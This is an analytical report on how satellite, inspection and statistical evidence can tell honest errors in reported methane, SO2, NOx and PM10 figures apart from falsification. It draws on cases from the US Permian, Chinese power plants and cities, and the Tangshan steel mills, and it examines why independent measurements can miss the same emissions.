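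The sites that Jervis and colleagues detected emitted 8.3 million tonnes of methane, which is 12% of the inventory they used for comparison and 24% of its emissions at the places they observed. GHGSat misses small leaks, so this gap does not show that the inventory is too high. Continuous monitoring at 940 American oil and gas facilities showed that 80–90% of the methane escaped at rates below 100 kg/h, according to the International Energy Agency's review *Recent insights from methane emissions studies*. In flights over the New Mexico part of the Permian, very large leaks accounted for a much higher share, about half. The detected plumes can still show where the inventory has put emissions in the wrong place. Jervis and colleagues found that their detections matched the inventory well by country but poorly by 20-km square.

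### Countries that reported too much

The Harvard inversion found emissions more than 50% above the reported total in 44 of 161 countries. In another quarter of the countries, its estimates were at least 23% below the reports. The largest downward corrections were for Russia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the estimate for waste alone was 4 million tonnes, or 68%, lower than the report.

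China reported 21.2 million tonnes of methane from coal mines, and the inversion found 14.0 million. Chinese mining has been moving towards surface mines, which emit less per tonne of coal, so a factor based on older, deeper mines would now be too high. The evidence on China's total methane emissions is mixed. *Observed changes in China's methane emissions linked to policy drivers* (Zhang and colleagues, 2022) estimated that human activity emitted 50 million tonnes a year in 2010–2017, close to the 54 million that China reported for 2014. *Towards verifying and improving estimations of China's CO2 and CH4 budgets* compared many such estimates and found that the reported figures were within the range of satellite-based estimates but above most estimates based on ground stations. China has few stations, and most are far from the main sources. None of this suggests that China hides methane in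 its national total.

If governments were understating their emissions to look clean, we would expect nearly all the errors to be in the same direction, although a country that has promised a percentage cut might prefer to start from a high figure. The errors by sector also weigh against widespread cheating. Worldwide, the Harvard estimates exceed reported emissions by 32% for oil and gas, 26% for rice, 17% for livestock and 16% for waste. In Bangladesh, the estimate for rice was seven times the reported amount. Rice farmers don't report their methane emissions and have no share price to protect. If crude formulas can produce a 26% gap for rice, a 32% gap for oil and gas is weak evidence of falsification.

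### How a change of factor changes a country's emissions

Russia used to calculate its oil and gas methane with an international default factor meant for developing countries, then switched to the one for developed countries. Its reported emissions fell from 25.0 to 4.1 million tonnes a year, a drop that the switch alone could have caused, without any change at the wells. Shen and colleagues used satellite data to estimate 9.4 million tonnes, with a wide range of 4.5 to 16.6 million because the TROPOMI instrument gets few good observations so far north. The new reported figure is closer to the satellite estimate than the old one, but still less than half of it.

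Nigeria, by contrast, adopted an emission factor at the top of the recommended range, and its reported emissions rose from 0.4 million tonnes for 2016 to 3.3 million for 2019. The satellite estimate was about 1.5 million, again with wide uncertainty, and Shen and colleagues concluded that the new reported figure should be 40–50% lower.

Both countries picked their emission factors from international guidelines. A government can change its reported total six- or eightfold this way without inventing a number, and a satellite cannot detect why it chose a particular factor. Russia's change suited Russia, but it also made the report more accurate.

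### Replies from the regulator and the industry

EPA's press office told Gizmodo in March 2026 that MethaneSAT's observations do not overlap in time with any methane data the agency has published. This is a fair point, since Williams and colleagues compare observations from 2024 and 2025 with an inventory for 2020, and American production grew in between. *Satellite-derived methane emissions reveal persistent gaps in global oil and gas mitigation*, by Omara, Williams and colleagues, accounts for this gap by scaling the 2020 inventory figures for 34 regions around the world in line with oil and gas production, which raises the total by about 25%.

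The adjustment is too small to close the gap in the Permian. Even if production there grew by 50%, EPA's 104 t/h would rise only to 156, about half of the satellite range's lower bound of 303. Comparing an annual average with a handful of daytime images also introduces some mismatch, but Williams and colleagues found that leaving out any one image made little difference to their regional estimates.

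The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main trade group, did not dispute the numbers in its reply to Inside Climate News. A spokesperson said the industry was working to reduce methane while meeting rising energy demand, and would work with the Trump administration on a "balanced approach".

Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democratic senator, asked eight companies in the Permian, including ExxonMobil and Chevron, for their current emissions estimates and measurement methods. This is better than asking whether their reports are wrong, because the answers could show whether a company has better figures than the ones it reports.

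### A wrong formula and a false report

Two hypothetical companies report methane from storage tanks using a prescribed factor of 2 tonnes per tank per year. Company A has 200 tanks and reports 400 tonnes, but its tanks are old and actually leak 1,600 tonnes. Company B has 300 tanks, for which the factor is accurate, so it emits 600 tonnes. But it lists only 200 tanks and also reports 400 tonnes.

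A satellite would find four times the reported emissions at company A, which is honest, but only one and a half times at company B, which is dishonest. Company B's gap would be within the error of many single satellite estimates. The size of a gap is therefore a good guide to how wrong a reported figure is, but a poor guide to whether somebody falsified it.

To tell the two apart, an investigator has to look at how the company arrived at its number. If the company's own records and the prescribed factor reproduce the reported figure, the arithmetic is correct, and the next step is to count the tanks to check those records. It would be falsification if the company had given a false count, deleted a leak record, altered an instrument reading, or replaced a measured result it was required to report with a lower one. Satellites can help investigators decide where to look, but MethaneSAT's area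 maps cannot be used to single out a company, even in the United States, because different operators' wells are mixed together in the same small area.

Several of the comparisons don't involve a self-report, so they can't show false reporting. In Turkmenistan, the databases that the satellite data contradicted so badly were compiled in Europe, not by the Turkmen government. The government's own report to the UN is also too low, by a factor of 2.4 in the study by Shen and colleagues and 3.8 in the Harvard study. This is a real reporting failure, but not necessarily cheating, since Shen and colleagues suggest that the formula leaves out many very large leaks.

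Some cases fall between an honest mistake and a forged figure. A company may follow the prescribed method while knowing from its own surveys that the result is far too low. Its report can comply fully with the rules and still mislead investors and the public about its total emissions. As satellites and aircraft keep finding the same gap between reported and measured emissions, it becomes harder for a large operator to claim that it didn't know.

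Companies have a strong incentive to keep such a formula, because one that measures its emissions will often look worse than a competitor that doesn't. If two identical companies each emit 400 tonnes, and one measures this while the other calculates 100 from a factor, a buyer who wants cleaner gas will choose the second. The second company can report too little without falsifying anything, because the official method gives a low number. This incentive helps explain the lobbying to loosen a stricter American method, which was forecast to multiply some companies' reported methane. More than 150 oil and gas companies, with 42% of world production, have joined a voluntary UN partnership under which they move from factors to measurements. They have found previously undetected emissions as a result, according to a UN report quoted in Energi Media's *Fossils' response to methane leaks improves too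 slowly*.

Only the regulator can remove this advantage, by requiring everyone to measure or by correcting the factors for all companies at once. Regulators have recently been ending or delaying methane rules instead. *New satellites see thousands of methane leaks. Governments shrug* (Colman, Weise and Schonhardt, 2026) reports that on 27 October 2026 President Trump announced the end of the previous administration's methane regulations, which he said would save $45 billion, and that the European Union is preparing to delay its own rules. Officials on both sides of the Atlantic argue that the rules would make energy scarcer and more expensive. Even when a satellite finds a large leak and the UN alerts those responsible, only 13% of alerts lead to any response, according to Global Issues' *Satellites can now spot methane leaks in real time* (2026).

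## How did outside data expose false plant and city readings?

Researchers studying Chinese air pollution have found that they can better tell falsified figures from honest mistakes by checking whether the gap between reported and outside figures is widest where cheating would help most. They have compared power stations under strict and loose limits, and city monitoring stations before and after local officials lost control of the data.

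### Power stations under two limits

On 1 July 2014, a stricter limit on sulphur dioxide took effect for China's existing coal-fired power stations. The old limit was 400 milligrams per cubic metre of flue gas. The new limit was 200 in most of the country and 50 in the "key regions", populous and badly polluted areas mostly around Beijing, the Yangtze River Delta and the Pearl River Delta. A plant emitting exactly at the old limit therefore had to cut its concentration by half in most places and by seven-eighths in a key region.

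Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, compared plants' own stack readings with measurements from OMI, an instrument on a NASA satellite. The stack readings were hourly and covered 256 plants in four provinces from November 2013 to July 2016. For the satellite figure, they averaged the sulphur dioxide columns within 35 km of each plant. Most Chinese plants have too many other plants nearby for this to work, so the comparison uses 35 plants that each accounted for at least half of the generating capacity within that radius.

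The researchers fitted the same model to the stack data and the satellite data:

ln(sulphur dioxide) = α × P + plant's average for the year + average for the calendar month + error

P is 0 before July 2014 and 1 afterwards, so α is the change at the deadline after adjusting for the season and each plant's usual level. The satellite version also adjusts for weather and missing observations. Because the model uses logarithms, α is in log points, and a change of −0.325 is a fall of 1 − exp(−0.325), or 28%.

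| Limit from July 2014 | Change in stack readings (standard error) | Change in satellite readings (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 mg per cubic metre | −0.325 (0.070), a 28% fall | −0.208 (0.074), a 19% fall |
| 50 mg per cubic metre (key regions) | −0.509 (0.239), a 40% fall | +0.004 (0.100), no change |

So the plants under the toughest limit reported the largest cut, but the satellite data showed no cut there. The result was much the same for plants above 1,000 megawatts. Their stack readings fell by 0.536 log points in the key regions, while the satellite figure rose by 0.016.

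### What the second group of plants adds

At the plants with the looser limit, the satellite figure fell by 0.64 times as much as the stack figure (0.208 ÷ 0.325). Data from these plants alone would not show that they had exaggerated their cuts, because the satellite also measures sulphur dioxide from other sources in the circle. If a plant supplies two-thirds of the total and cuts its emissions by 28%, the total falls by only about 19%. When Karplus and colleagues kept only plants with at least 70% of the local generating capacity, the two falls were almost equal in the regions with the looser limit, at 0.268 and 0.270.

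Neighbouring sources should dilute the satellite signal about equally in the key regions and elsewhere, since the isolated plants had on average 81% of the generating capacity in their circles in the key regions and 82% elsewhere. Faults in the satellite or in the formula that turns light into columns should also affect both groups about equally, because they don't depend on which limit a plant has to meet. Comparing the two groups therefore removes many of the errors that make a single gap hard to interpret, but keeps the effect of a plant manager's temptation to cheat, which does depend on the limit.

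The comparison would still mislead if another difference between the regions hid a real cut. For example, factories near the key-region plants might have increased their emissions just as the plants reduced theirs. Karplus and colleagues checked the stack readings of other large emitters within 35 km and found no significant change, with a slight decrease estimated in the key regions. This is reassuring, though those readings are also self-reported. The pattern also remained when they excluded the winter months, when heating boilers run.

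Gaps in the stack data support the same conclusion. Plants sometimes stopped reporting, for 19 days on average, and said this was because their pollution controls were not working properly. In the regions with the looser limit, readings were similar in the 15 days before and after a gap. In the key regions after the deadline, readings showed much better compliance after a gap than before it. Plants may have used the time to repair their equipment or to adjust the monitor.

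Plants had reasons to falsify data rather than report emissions above the limit. According to Karplus and colleagues, the penalties for falsifying data had historically been lower than those for breaking the limit, and the early rules didn't tell inspectors how to identify false data.

The researchers also offer an explanation in which every reading is true. Not all boilers had monitors, so a plant could clean up a monitored boiler, run it less, and burn more coal in a dirtier, unmonitored one. The reported concentration would fall while the plant's total emissions stayed about the same. This would defeat the purpose of the limit, but an investigator who checked the monitor would find nothing wrong with it. *Tracking emissions in China*, an article by Stauffer from MIT's energy institute, reports that Karplus considered manipulation "plausible", and the data don't support a much stronger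 conclusion.

### How strong is the plant evidence?

If the key-region plants had made the cuts they reported, and the satellite had picked up the same fraction as elsewhere, its reading should have fallen by about 0.33 log points (0.64 × 0.509). Instead, it rose by 0.004. The satellite estimate has a standard error of 0.100, so the gap is about 3.3 standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance.

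However, this calculation treats the reported cut as exact, and its standard error is 0.239. Multiplying that by 0.64 gives an error of 0.153 in the predicted satellite fall. Combined with the satellite's own error, it comes to:

√(0.100² + 0.153²) = 0.183

The shortfall is then only about 1.8 standard errors. The ratio of 0.64 is itself an estimate, and including its error brings the figure down to about 1.5. (These calculations assume that the errors are unrelated. If unusual months at a few plants affected both the stack and satellite readings, some of the error would cancel out and the evidence would be stronger than this.)

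The sample is also small. The key-region estimates use 190 monthly observations, and no plant could contribute more than 33 of them, so there were at least six plants but possibly not many more. The usual methods tend to underestimate standard errors when there are so few plants.

Karplus and colleagues ran a placebo test by repeating the analysis with an imaginary deadline in July 2015, when no limit changed. They should have found no effect, and the stack readings did not fall (+0.107, standard error 0.082). The satellite estimate was −0.129 (standard error 0.154). They describe this as very small, but it is 70% of the 0.183 fall they found for the same set of plants at the real deadline. The standard error is so large that the estimate is compatible with both no change and a bigger fall than the one at the real deadline. The placebo test also pools the two groups of plants, so it cannot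 show whether a difference between them might appear by chance.

The model's "no change" result depends on how the second half of 2014 differed from the first. The model gives each plant a separate average for each calendar year, and 2014 is the only year with months on both sides of the deadline. The other years mainly help to estimate the seasons, so a scrubber installed in 2015 would hardly affect the result. In the full sample of 256 plants, the average satellite column was 19% lower after the deadline than before it in the key regions, and 16% lower elsewhere. These simple averages suggest that the air in the key regions eventually got cleaner, but they do not refute the main result, because they ignore weather and season and include many crowded areas.

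The plants also reported many violations. In the key regions, the share of hours in which they reported meeting the limit dropped from nearly 100% to about half, and the average reported concentration after the deadline was 65 milligrams, above the limit of 50. A manager who could type in any number would presumably have chosen a lower one. Karplus told Stauffer that the plants "could be both manipulating their data and complying less". That seems possible if managers cheated only in part, for instance by switching monitors off during the worst hours.

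The study is a good reason to inspect key-region plants before others, but it is weak support for fining any one of them because it estimates a group average and does not identify individual offenders.

### City stations before and after automation

The evidence on city air is stronger. Until about 2013, local environmental bureaus sent their stations' readings to the central government, which did not validate them. Officials whose promotion depended partly on clean air could leave out the worst hours or write down a lower number. The government then connected the stations to a system that sends readings to Beijing in real time and sets off an alert when nearby stations disagree.

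Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, collected the exact date of this change for 123 cities with 654 stations. They studied PM10, airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across. The instruments and method for measuring PM10 stayed the same, so any sudden jump in readings on the day of the switch had to come from either the air or how people handled the data.

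The American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022), which summarises the published study, reports that PM10 readings jumped by 28.2 micrograms per cubic metre, or roughly 30% of the average level after automation. The 2020 working paper had put the jump at 35%. Satellite measurements of haze showed no jump, and neither did the air monitors at US consulates in five Chinese cities. Both should have recorded a change if the air had really become 30% dirtier overnight. The haze measurement is monthly and covers the whole column of air, so it is a rough check on street-level conditions, but a 30% rise across more than a hundred cities would be hard to miss.

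Here, unlike at the power stations, the outside data show that the air stayed the same while the reported PM10 figure changed. This rules out the most obvious innocent explanation, that the air itself had changed, but it doesn't provide a better estimate of PM10.

Greenstone and colleagues tested several other explanations for the jump. Cities could automate early, and might have picked a clean season to hide the jump. Those that waited for the deadline had a larger increase than average. Many cities automated on 1 January, in the middle of the most polluted season, so the researchers also compared cities that switched on 1 January 2013 with cities that switched a year later. Reported PM10 rose by roughly a quarter to a third in the first group relative to the second, and the difference lasted at least a year. The new system also required 20 hours of readings for a valid daily average instead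 of 12, but applying this standard was not enough to produce the jump.

The size of the jump matched the officials' incentives. Before automation, the central government judged cities by an index based on the worst pollutant, which was PM10 on more than 90% of days. Officials therefore had little to gain from underreporting the other two pollutants in the index, NO2 and sulphur dioxide. When monitoring was automated, reported NO2 rose by only 6%, and sulphur dioxide did not change significantly. This comparison is cleaner than the one between power stations because the readings for all three pollutants came from the same monitoring stations, under the same officials, on the same day. A general improvement in record-keeping should have affected all three.

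Of the 74 cities with records complete enough for a separate estimate, 33 had a statistically significant increase in reported PM10 after the switch. Chance alone would produce about two. The increases tended to be larger in poorer cities and in cities where the air was actually dirtier, whose officials had more reason to underreport. Another 49 cities had stopped reporting PM10 for more than two months before the switch, so their individual before-and-after comparisons are unreliable.

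The false readings affected what people did. When monitoring became automatic, searches for face masks roughly tripled and searches for air filters rose by 17–20%. Greenstone and colleagues cannot say how much of the increase was due to the more accurate numbers, because the change came with a publicity campaign about air pollution.

Automation prevented the easiest form of cheating, editing the figures before submitting them, but it could not guarantee that the instruments were measuring outside air. Caixin's *Court Papers Reveal How Officials Faked Xi'an Air Pollution Readings* (2018) reports that four government employees in Xi'an tampered with air-quality monitors 28 times in early 2016, although the city already had an automated station that sent its data to the national centre every hour.

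### A case where the official figures held up

China also claimed large cuts in NOx, and here satellite data supported the claim. The five-year plan for 2011 to 2015 called for national emissions to fall by 10%. De Foy, Lu and Streets (2016), in *Satellite NO2 retrievals suggest China has exceeded its NOx reduction goals*, examined eleven years of NO2 columns over 18 polluted areas. They used a regression to separate the yearly trend from the effects of weather, season and day of the week, then compared the trend with the official inventories.

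In most areas the columns rose until about 2011 and then fell steeply, as did the official emissions. The correlation between the two was 0.86 to 0.95 in Xi'an, Chongqing, Nanjing and Hangzhou. Pollution controls were a plausible cause of the fall, since the share of coal-fired capacity with equipment to remove NOx from flue gas rose from 17% to 83% between 2011 and 2014. By 2014, the columns over most main urban areas were around 30% below their peak, and they fell further in 2015. An economic slowdown also contributed, and de Foy and colleagues could not separate its effect from that of the controls. This does not matter for checking whether officials reported the total honestly, since emissions fell either way.

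Wuhan was the main exception. Its official NOx emissions fell fairly steadily, by more than 35% overall, while satellite data showed a large increase until 2012 and then a sharp drop. The researchers checked the city's other statistics to see which was right. Industrial energy use and coal-fired power generation had grown, and industrial sulphur dioxide before filtering had risen by 54%. Only the figure for NOx before filtering had fallen, which made little sense for a city burning more coal. When the researchers replaced that figure with one that followed the sulphur dioxide trend, and kept the official rate of NOx removal, the resulting emissions estimate agreed much better with the satellite data.

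They suspect a problem in how the statistics were compiled and do not allege fraud. The Wuhan correction is convincing because the local records conflicted with each other as well as with the satellite data.

Even in the areas with good agreement, a few plants could have falsified their readings without visibly changing the trend, because each of the 18 areas was about 100 km across and the inventories covered all the traffic and industry inside it. So this study does not contradict the one by Karplus and colleagues, which examined a different pollutant at a small number of plants around one deadline.

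### Has NO2 exposed a false plant reading?

The best-known study of false plant data used sulphur dioxide rather than NO2, and there seems to be no published case in which satellite NO2 exposed a falsified stack reading. One reason is that vehicles also emit NO2. Stauffer reports that Karplus chose sulphur dioxide because large industrial plants emit it and vehicles do not, so the satellite signal is easier to link to a power station. Another obstacle is that the chemistry of young NO2 plumes is uncertain.

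A simple comparison of reported emissions with satellite readings can go badly wrong. *Evolution of SO2 and NOx Emissions from Several Large Combustion Plants* (Constantin, Bocăneala and colleagues, 2020) compared the reported NOx emissions of ten large European power stations from 2005 to 2015 with the NO2 that the satellite instrument OMI measured above them. Reported emissions fell at most of the plants, while the satellite readings mostly rose. For the German plant the correlation was −0.67, so the satellite tended to record more NO2 in years when the plant reported less NOx.

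This does not prove that the plants falsified their reports, because the satellite's pixels covered about 300 square kilometres and included traffic, towns and other factories. A cold winter in 2010–11 probably raised the satellite readings too, since people burned more fuel for heating and NO2 lasts longer in cold air. Constantin and colleagues point to such causes and do not accuse the plants, though they admit that some of the differences remain unexplained. They could not have separated any falsification from background pollution, because they had no group of plants with a weaker reason to cheat and no date on which that reason changed.

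Researchers have also used NO2 to look for sources missing from official records, which is a different problem from false readings at listed sources. Lu, Cohen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Identifying Missing Sources and Reducing NOx Emissions Uncertainty over China*.

In *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026) studied the closest case at a single plant, a gas-fired plant in Southaven, Mississippi, that powers SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 data centre. They used TEMPO, a NASA instrument that stays above North America and maps NO2 every hour. They rotated the images so that the wind always blew in the same direction, averaged them over two weeks, and subtracted the pattern from before the plant existed. Between April–July 2025 and the same months of 2026, the average NO2 column within 10 km of the plant rose by 50%. A neighbouring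 power station emitted only about 20 kg/h, too little to explain the increase, and the wind had weakened by only about 15%.

Gauld and colleagues estimate that the plant emitted 870 kg/h after February 2026, with a standard error of 165. That is roughly 19 times the rate of about 47 kg/h implied by a permit the state issued in March 2026. The satellite method first gave 489 kg/h, which they multiplied by 1.78 because the method had underestimated emissions by that factor at seven American power stations with stack monitors. The uncorrected figure is still about ten times the permitted level.

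But this was not a false reading. The permit was for 41 permanent turbines with equipment to remove NOx, but construction was late and the company was running temporary turbines instead. According to records the company gave the state, the site had 69 turbines by late July, and only 14 had the equipment. Anyone who read those records could have predicted that emissions would be far above the permitted level, though not by how much. The method also has a high detection limit. It would not have detected the plant at 47 kg/h, so a satellite of this kind could catch a plant that exceeded its permit tenfold but probably not one that exceeded it by half.

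### How the Tangshan steel mills were caught

An inspection exposed the most heavily punished case of false emissions data in China. Tangshan, about 150 km from Beijing, makes more steel than any other city in the world. In March 2021, smog covered Beijing during the national legislature's annual meetings, according to Caixin's *China's Carbon-Reduction Plans Turn Up the Heat on Steel Capital* (2021). Tangshan declared a pollution alert on 8 March and told its heavy industry to cut production. Three days later the environment minister, Huang Runqiu, arrived without warning. Reuters (2021) reported that his team found four mills producing at high rates during the alert, with falsified production records.

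The inspectors could detect the false records without satellite data because they were in the mills and could see that a furnace was running when its records implied otherwise. Zhao (2021), in *Enterprises probed in pollution complaint*, names the four companies and says they had deleted some of their production records and made up others.

The inquiry then spread from production records to emissions monitors. Workers at a monitoring contractor had destroyed devices and networks to help one of the four, Jinma Steel, according to Sixth Tone's *12 Arrested in Hebei for Fabricating Emission Data*. At another mill, Songting, employees had unplugged the tubes that carry flue gas to the analyser. Caixin's *Steel Company Employees Indicted for Falsifying Emissions Data* (2021) reports that staff of the contractor who maintained the monitors noticed this, took money to keep quiet, and helped with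 the deception. According to the indictment, they were paid 200,000 yuan in January and February. The scheme ended that March, when inspectors found the mill producing in violation of the rules.

In January 2022 the city announced prison sentences of six to eighteen months for 47 people from four mills, according to The Star's *China jails almost 50 steel executives for faking emissions data* (2022). Mining.com's copy of the story lists Jinma and Songting among the mills, but not the other three that the minister's team had caught on its first visit. Two of the companies also had to pay fines of 4 to 7 million yuan.

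Outside evidence played a small part, since the smog gave the minister a reason to go to Tangshan. But he could not have worked out from the smog which of the city's roughly two dozen mills to visit. A satellite like the one Karplus and colleagues used would not have helped much. Its pixels are larger than a steelworks, and researchers need months of its data to see a change, whereas a pollution alert lasts days.

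Unannounced visits have continued to turn up false data. Hou (2023), in *Air polluters lambasted after surprise inspections*, describes one round, in which inspectors suspected one company of interfering with its online monitors to hide a violation and found that a coking plant in Shaanxi province had diluted its waste gas. Mixing flue gas with an equal volume of clean air halves the concentration a stack monitor reads, unless the regulator corrects for the extra air, but the plant still emits the same mass of pollutants.

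## When do separate measurements miss the same thing?

Outside measurements can fail even when every plant and official is honest. If one satellite can't detect certain emissions, a second of similar design will usually miss them too. The two will agree, so a report that is too low will seem to have passed two checks.

### Leaks below the detection limit

An instrument's detection limit is the smallest emission rate it can reliably detect under stated conditions. The IEA puts the limit for Carbon Mapper's Tanager-1 satellite at about 100 kg/h. Above that rate, the satellite has a 90% chance of detecting a plume, depending on conditions. If its misses are independent, there is a 1% chance that two passes will both miss a 100 kg/h leak. Both passes would miss a 5 kg/h leak, and a hundred more passes probably would too.

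Williams, Omara and colleagues (2025), in *Small emission sources in aggregate disproportionately account for a large majority*, estimated how much American methane escapes at such low rates. They compiled 1,901 ground-based measurements from wells, compressor stations and processing plants, made with methods that can detect about 0.1 kg/h. They then ran 500 simulations of emissions from all 674,000 or so facilities operating in 2021, basing each facility's rate on the measurements for its type. Facilities emitting less than 100 kg/h accounted for 70% of the methane (95% range 61–81%), and those emitting less than 10 kg/h accounted for 30%. Imaging satellites with a detection limit of 200 kg/h would capture only about 21% of the total, even if they mapped every site in the country.

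Low-producing wells are the main reason. About 542,000 of the sites produce less than the equivalent of 15 barrels of oil a day. They emit 1.3 kg/h on average, so Tanager-1 would have to be nearly 80 times as sensitive to detect a typical one. Together they emit roughly 700 tonnes per hour, or 44% of the national total. ProPublica reports that an effort within EPA to undo the federal methane rules would bring relief to the owners of the country's 700,000 low-producing, or "stripper," wells. Imaging satellites won't find the leaks if those owners stop looking for them.

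Researchers disagree about whether small leaks dominate. *US oil and gas system emissions from nearly one million aerial site measurements* (Sherwin and colleagues, 2024) combined 15 aerial campaigns over six regions and attributed most of the methane to a small fraction of sites. Many of its measurements came from flights that Williams and colleagues also used for comparison, so the disagreement is mostly about what to assume where the flights are uninformative.

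One assumption concerns sites that the aircraft passed over only once or twice. Sherwin and colleagues treated those observations as typical, so a site caught emitting on its only flyover counted as emitting all the time. An earlier analysis of the same flights had instead applied the on-off pattern of sites with more visits. The other assumption concerns leaks too small for the aircraft to detect. Sherwin and colleagues estimated these with a model of well equipment and, for compressor stations and processing plants, EPA's emission factors. On average across seven campaigns, their estimates were 31% higher for large leaks and 52% lower for small ones than those of the earlier analysis. If the earlier analysis had attributed half of a region's methane to large leaks and half to small ones, these changes would raise the large leaks' share to 73%.

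The evidence for small leaks seems stronger where it doesn't depend on such assumptions. In four basins, aircraft surveys that could detect leaks down to about 3 kg/h found a distribution of leak sizes close to the simulated one. Continuous monitors at 940 sites also showed that most methane escaped at low rates. But the ground measurements include only 20 processing plants and few very large leaks, so the simulation has to extrapolate for the largest leaks. Most of the researchers also work for the Environmental Defense Fund or MethaneSAT, whose satellite measured the diffuse emissions that imaging satellites miss. And in the New Mexico part of the Permian, very large leaks supplied about half of the methane, though smaller ones still supplied the rest.

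The 70% is not exactly the share that satellites miss, because the simulation gives each facility an average rate for the year. A tank that vents 1,000 kg/h for 5% of the time averages 50 kg/h, so it counts as a small source, but Tanager-1 could detect it if the satellite passed over while the tank was venting.

Area mappers such as MethaneSAT avoid much of this problem because they measure a region's total emissions. Around the Turkmen city of Mary, TROPOMI has detected many methane hotspots where three imaging instruments have found almost no plumes. In their MethaneSAT study, Williams and colleagues suggest that the imagers found so few because operators rarely pointed them there, or because the emissions come from many scattered sources below the detection limit.

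### Several plants in one reading

An area-mapping satellite can measure total emissions and still be useless for checking a particular plant. Karplus and colleagues averaged satellite readings over a 35 km radius around each Chinese power station, but only 16% of the stations accounted for at least half of the generating capacity within that radius. For the rest, most of the signal probably came from other sources.

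Suppose a station supplies 10% of the sulphur dioxide in its circle and reports that it has halved its emissions. If the report is true and its neighbours' emissions stay the same, the satellite reading should fall by 5%. In the key regions, the standard error on the average change for the whole group of isolated stations was about 10%, so the satellite could not have distinguished a real cut at this one station from an invented one.

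The isolation requirement also removed a larger share of the evidence from the key regions, where stations faced the toughest limit. These regions had 113 of the 256 stations in the data (44%) but supplied only 190 of the 901 monthly observations from isolated stations (21%). Key regions are populous and industrial, so a station there is more likely to have neighbours. The requirement therefore unintentionally made the stations with the strongest reason to cheat the hardest to check. Isolated stations may also behave differently from those in industrial clusters, so applying the study's results to the other 84% is risky.

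### Clouds, winters and nights

*The geography factor* (Shannon and Binietoglou, 2025) maps where cloud, weak winter light, dark surfaces and mountains interfere with the reflected sunlight that methane satellites need. It found that 29% of the world's onshore oil and gas production and 30% of its coal production are in such places. In Indonesia, cloud and rugged terrain may hamper some satellite products over areas that produce 84% of the country's coal. This helps explain why the Harvard inversion had too few observations there to correct the reported methane.

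TROPOMI passes over every day, but most of its measurements fail. *Machine Learning for Methane Detection and Quantification from Space* (2024), a survey of methods, puts the success rate over land at 3%, or about 11 usable days a year for an average pixel. The rate is much higher over deserts and lower over cloudy regions. Where broken cloud would spoil one of TROPOMI's pixels, an instrument with smaller pixels can sometimes detect a plume through a gap.

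A successful measurement may still be biased. Deserts are very bright in the infrared light that methane absorbs, while snow is very dark, and TROPOMI's methane readings are sensitive to both. *Satellite-based emissions estimate indicates progress toward China's methane mitigation goals* (2026) leaves out western China for this reason. It cites an earlier study in which TROPOMI gave higher emissions than GOSAT, a Japanese satellite, over the north-west of the country. The likely cause is a TROPOMI bias between December and March. Another year of TROPOMI data would have repeated the bias, whereas a different instrument revealed it. (The excluded area has only about 8% of China's methane emissions according to inventories, so the omission probably matters little for the national total.)

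These satellites can't measure emissions at night. Sherwin told KVIA that American emissions might be lower at night, but that the aerial campaigns had no measurements to show it. If an oilfield emits 10 t/h for twelve hours of daylight, when crews are working, and 4 t/h overnight, its average is 7 t/h. A perfectly accurate daytime satellite would measure 10 t/h, and adding more daytime satellites wouldn't correct the error. Similarly, MethaneSAT's images of the San Joaquin region may understate its annual emissions by about 10% because of the months in which the satellite took them.

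Intermittent leaks are an easier problem if they come and go at random. The average oil or gas site in GHGSat's data was visibly emitting 16% of the time. A satellite needs 18 clear passes to have a 95% chance of catching such a site emitting at least once, since 0.84¹⁸ is just under 0.05. If cloud blocks four out of five passes, it needs about 90. More satellites would complete those passes sooner, but extra daytime passes won't catch a release that always happens at night, whether by routine or because the operator planned it.

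### Estimates that start from the inventory

Some satellite estimates partly repeat the figures they are supposed to check. An inversion usually starts from an earlier estimate of the emissions, called a prior, which often comes from an inventory. For a single source, the calculation comes down to a weighted average:

estimate = (1 − k) × prior + k × observation

The weight k lies between 0 and 1, and is larger when the observations are more certain relative to the prior. Suppose an inventory puts an oilfield's emissions at 10 t/h, while the satellite data alone imply 40. With equal weights, k is 0.5 and the estimate is 25. If cloud leaves only a few usable observations and k falls to 0.1, the estimate is 13. An auditor who compared 13 with 10 would find a gap of only 30%, although the satellite data alone imply emissions four times the inventory's figure.

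This is a sensible way to estimate emissions, because a few noisy observations shouldn't overturn everything known about an oilfield. It is a poor way to audit the inventory, though, and a second satellite may not improve matters. Suppose that its data also imply 40 and that its analysts use the same prior with equal weights. They also get 25, and the average of the two published estimates is 25. Somebody who pooled the original observations would count the prior only once:

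(10 + 40 + 40) ÷ 3 = 30

Adding a third satellite would raise the pooled figure to 32.5, but the average of the published estimates would stay at 25. The three research groups would agree closely on a number well below what any of their instruments had indicated.

Signs of this effect appear in the United States. In most basins, the ground-based simulation by Williams and colleagues agrees well with satellite inversions. But in the Appalachian, Bakken, Greater Green River and Denver–Julesburg basins, it gives more than twice as much methane as inversions that start from an inventory. All four basins have relatively few TROPOMI observations, so the inversions there would have stayed closer to their low starting figures. The evidence is not conclusive, because the basins also contain livestock, landfills and coal mines that complicate the satellite estimates. The simulation could also be too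 high there, because it applies measurements from across the country to every basin.

MethaneSAT's totals don't have this problem. The starting distribution for each cell doesn't come from an inventory, so an error in EPA's or EDGAR's map can't bias the total. But Williams and colleagues then divide the total between industries in the proportions given by inventories. They add together two inventories for each sector, so a source missing from one is still counted if the other includes it. If a source is missing from both, the split is wrong and the satellite data can't correct it.

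Outside the United States, EDGAR is one of the two inventories used for every sector, and Williams and colleagues also compare their results with EDGAR. In the Uzbek region, their estimate of 100 t/h from oil and gas is similar to EDGAR's, but it depends on attributing 52% of the satellite total of 192 t/h to oil and gas. The uncertainty range for that share is 37–70%, so oil and gas could emit from about 71 to 134 t/h even if the total were exact. The agreement on oil and gas is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement on the total would be.

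The researchers label a cell's methane as of unknown origin only if the satellite total is more than 100 times the combined inventories. If the total is 50 times the combined inventories, the inventories have missed 98% of the methane, but the researchers still use their proportions to attribute it to industries.

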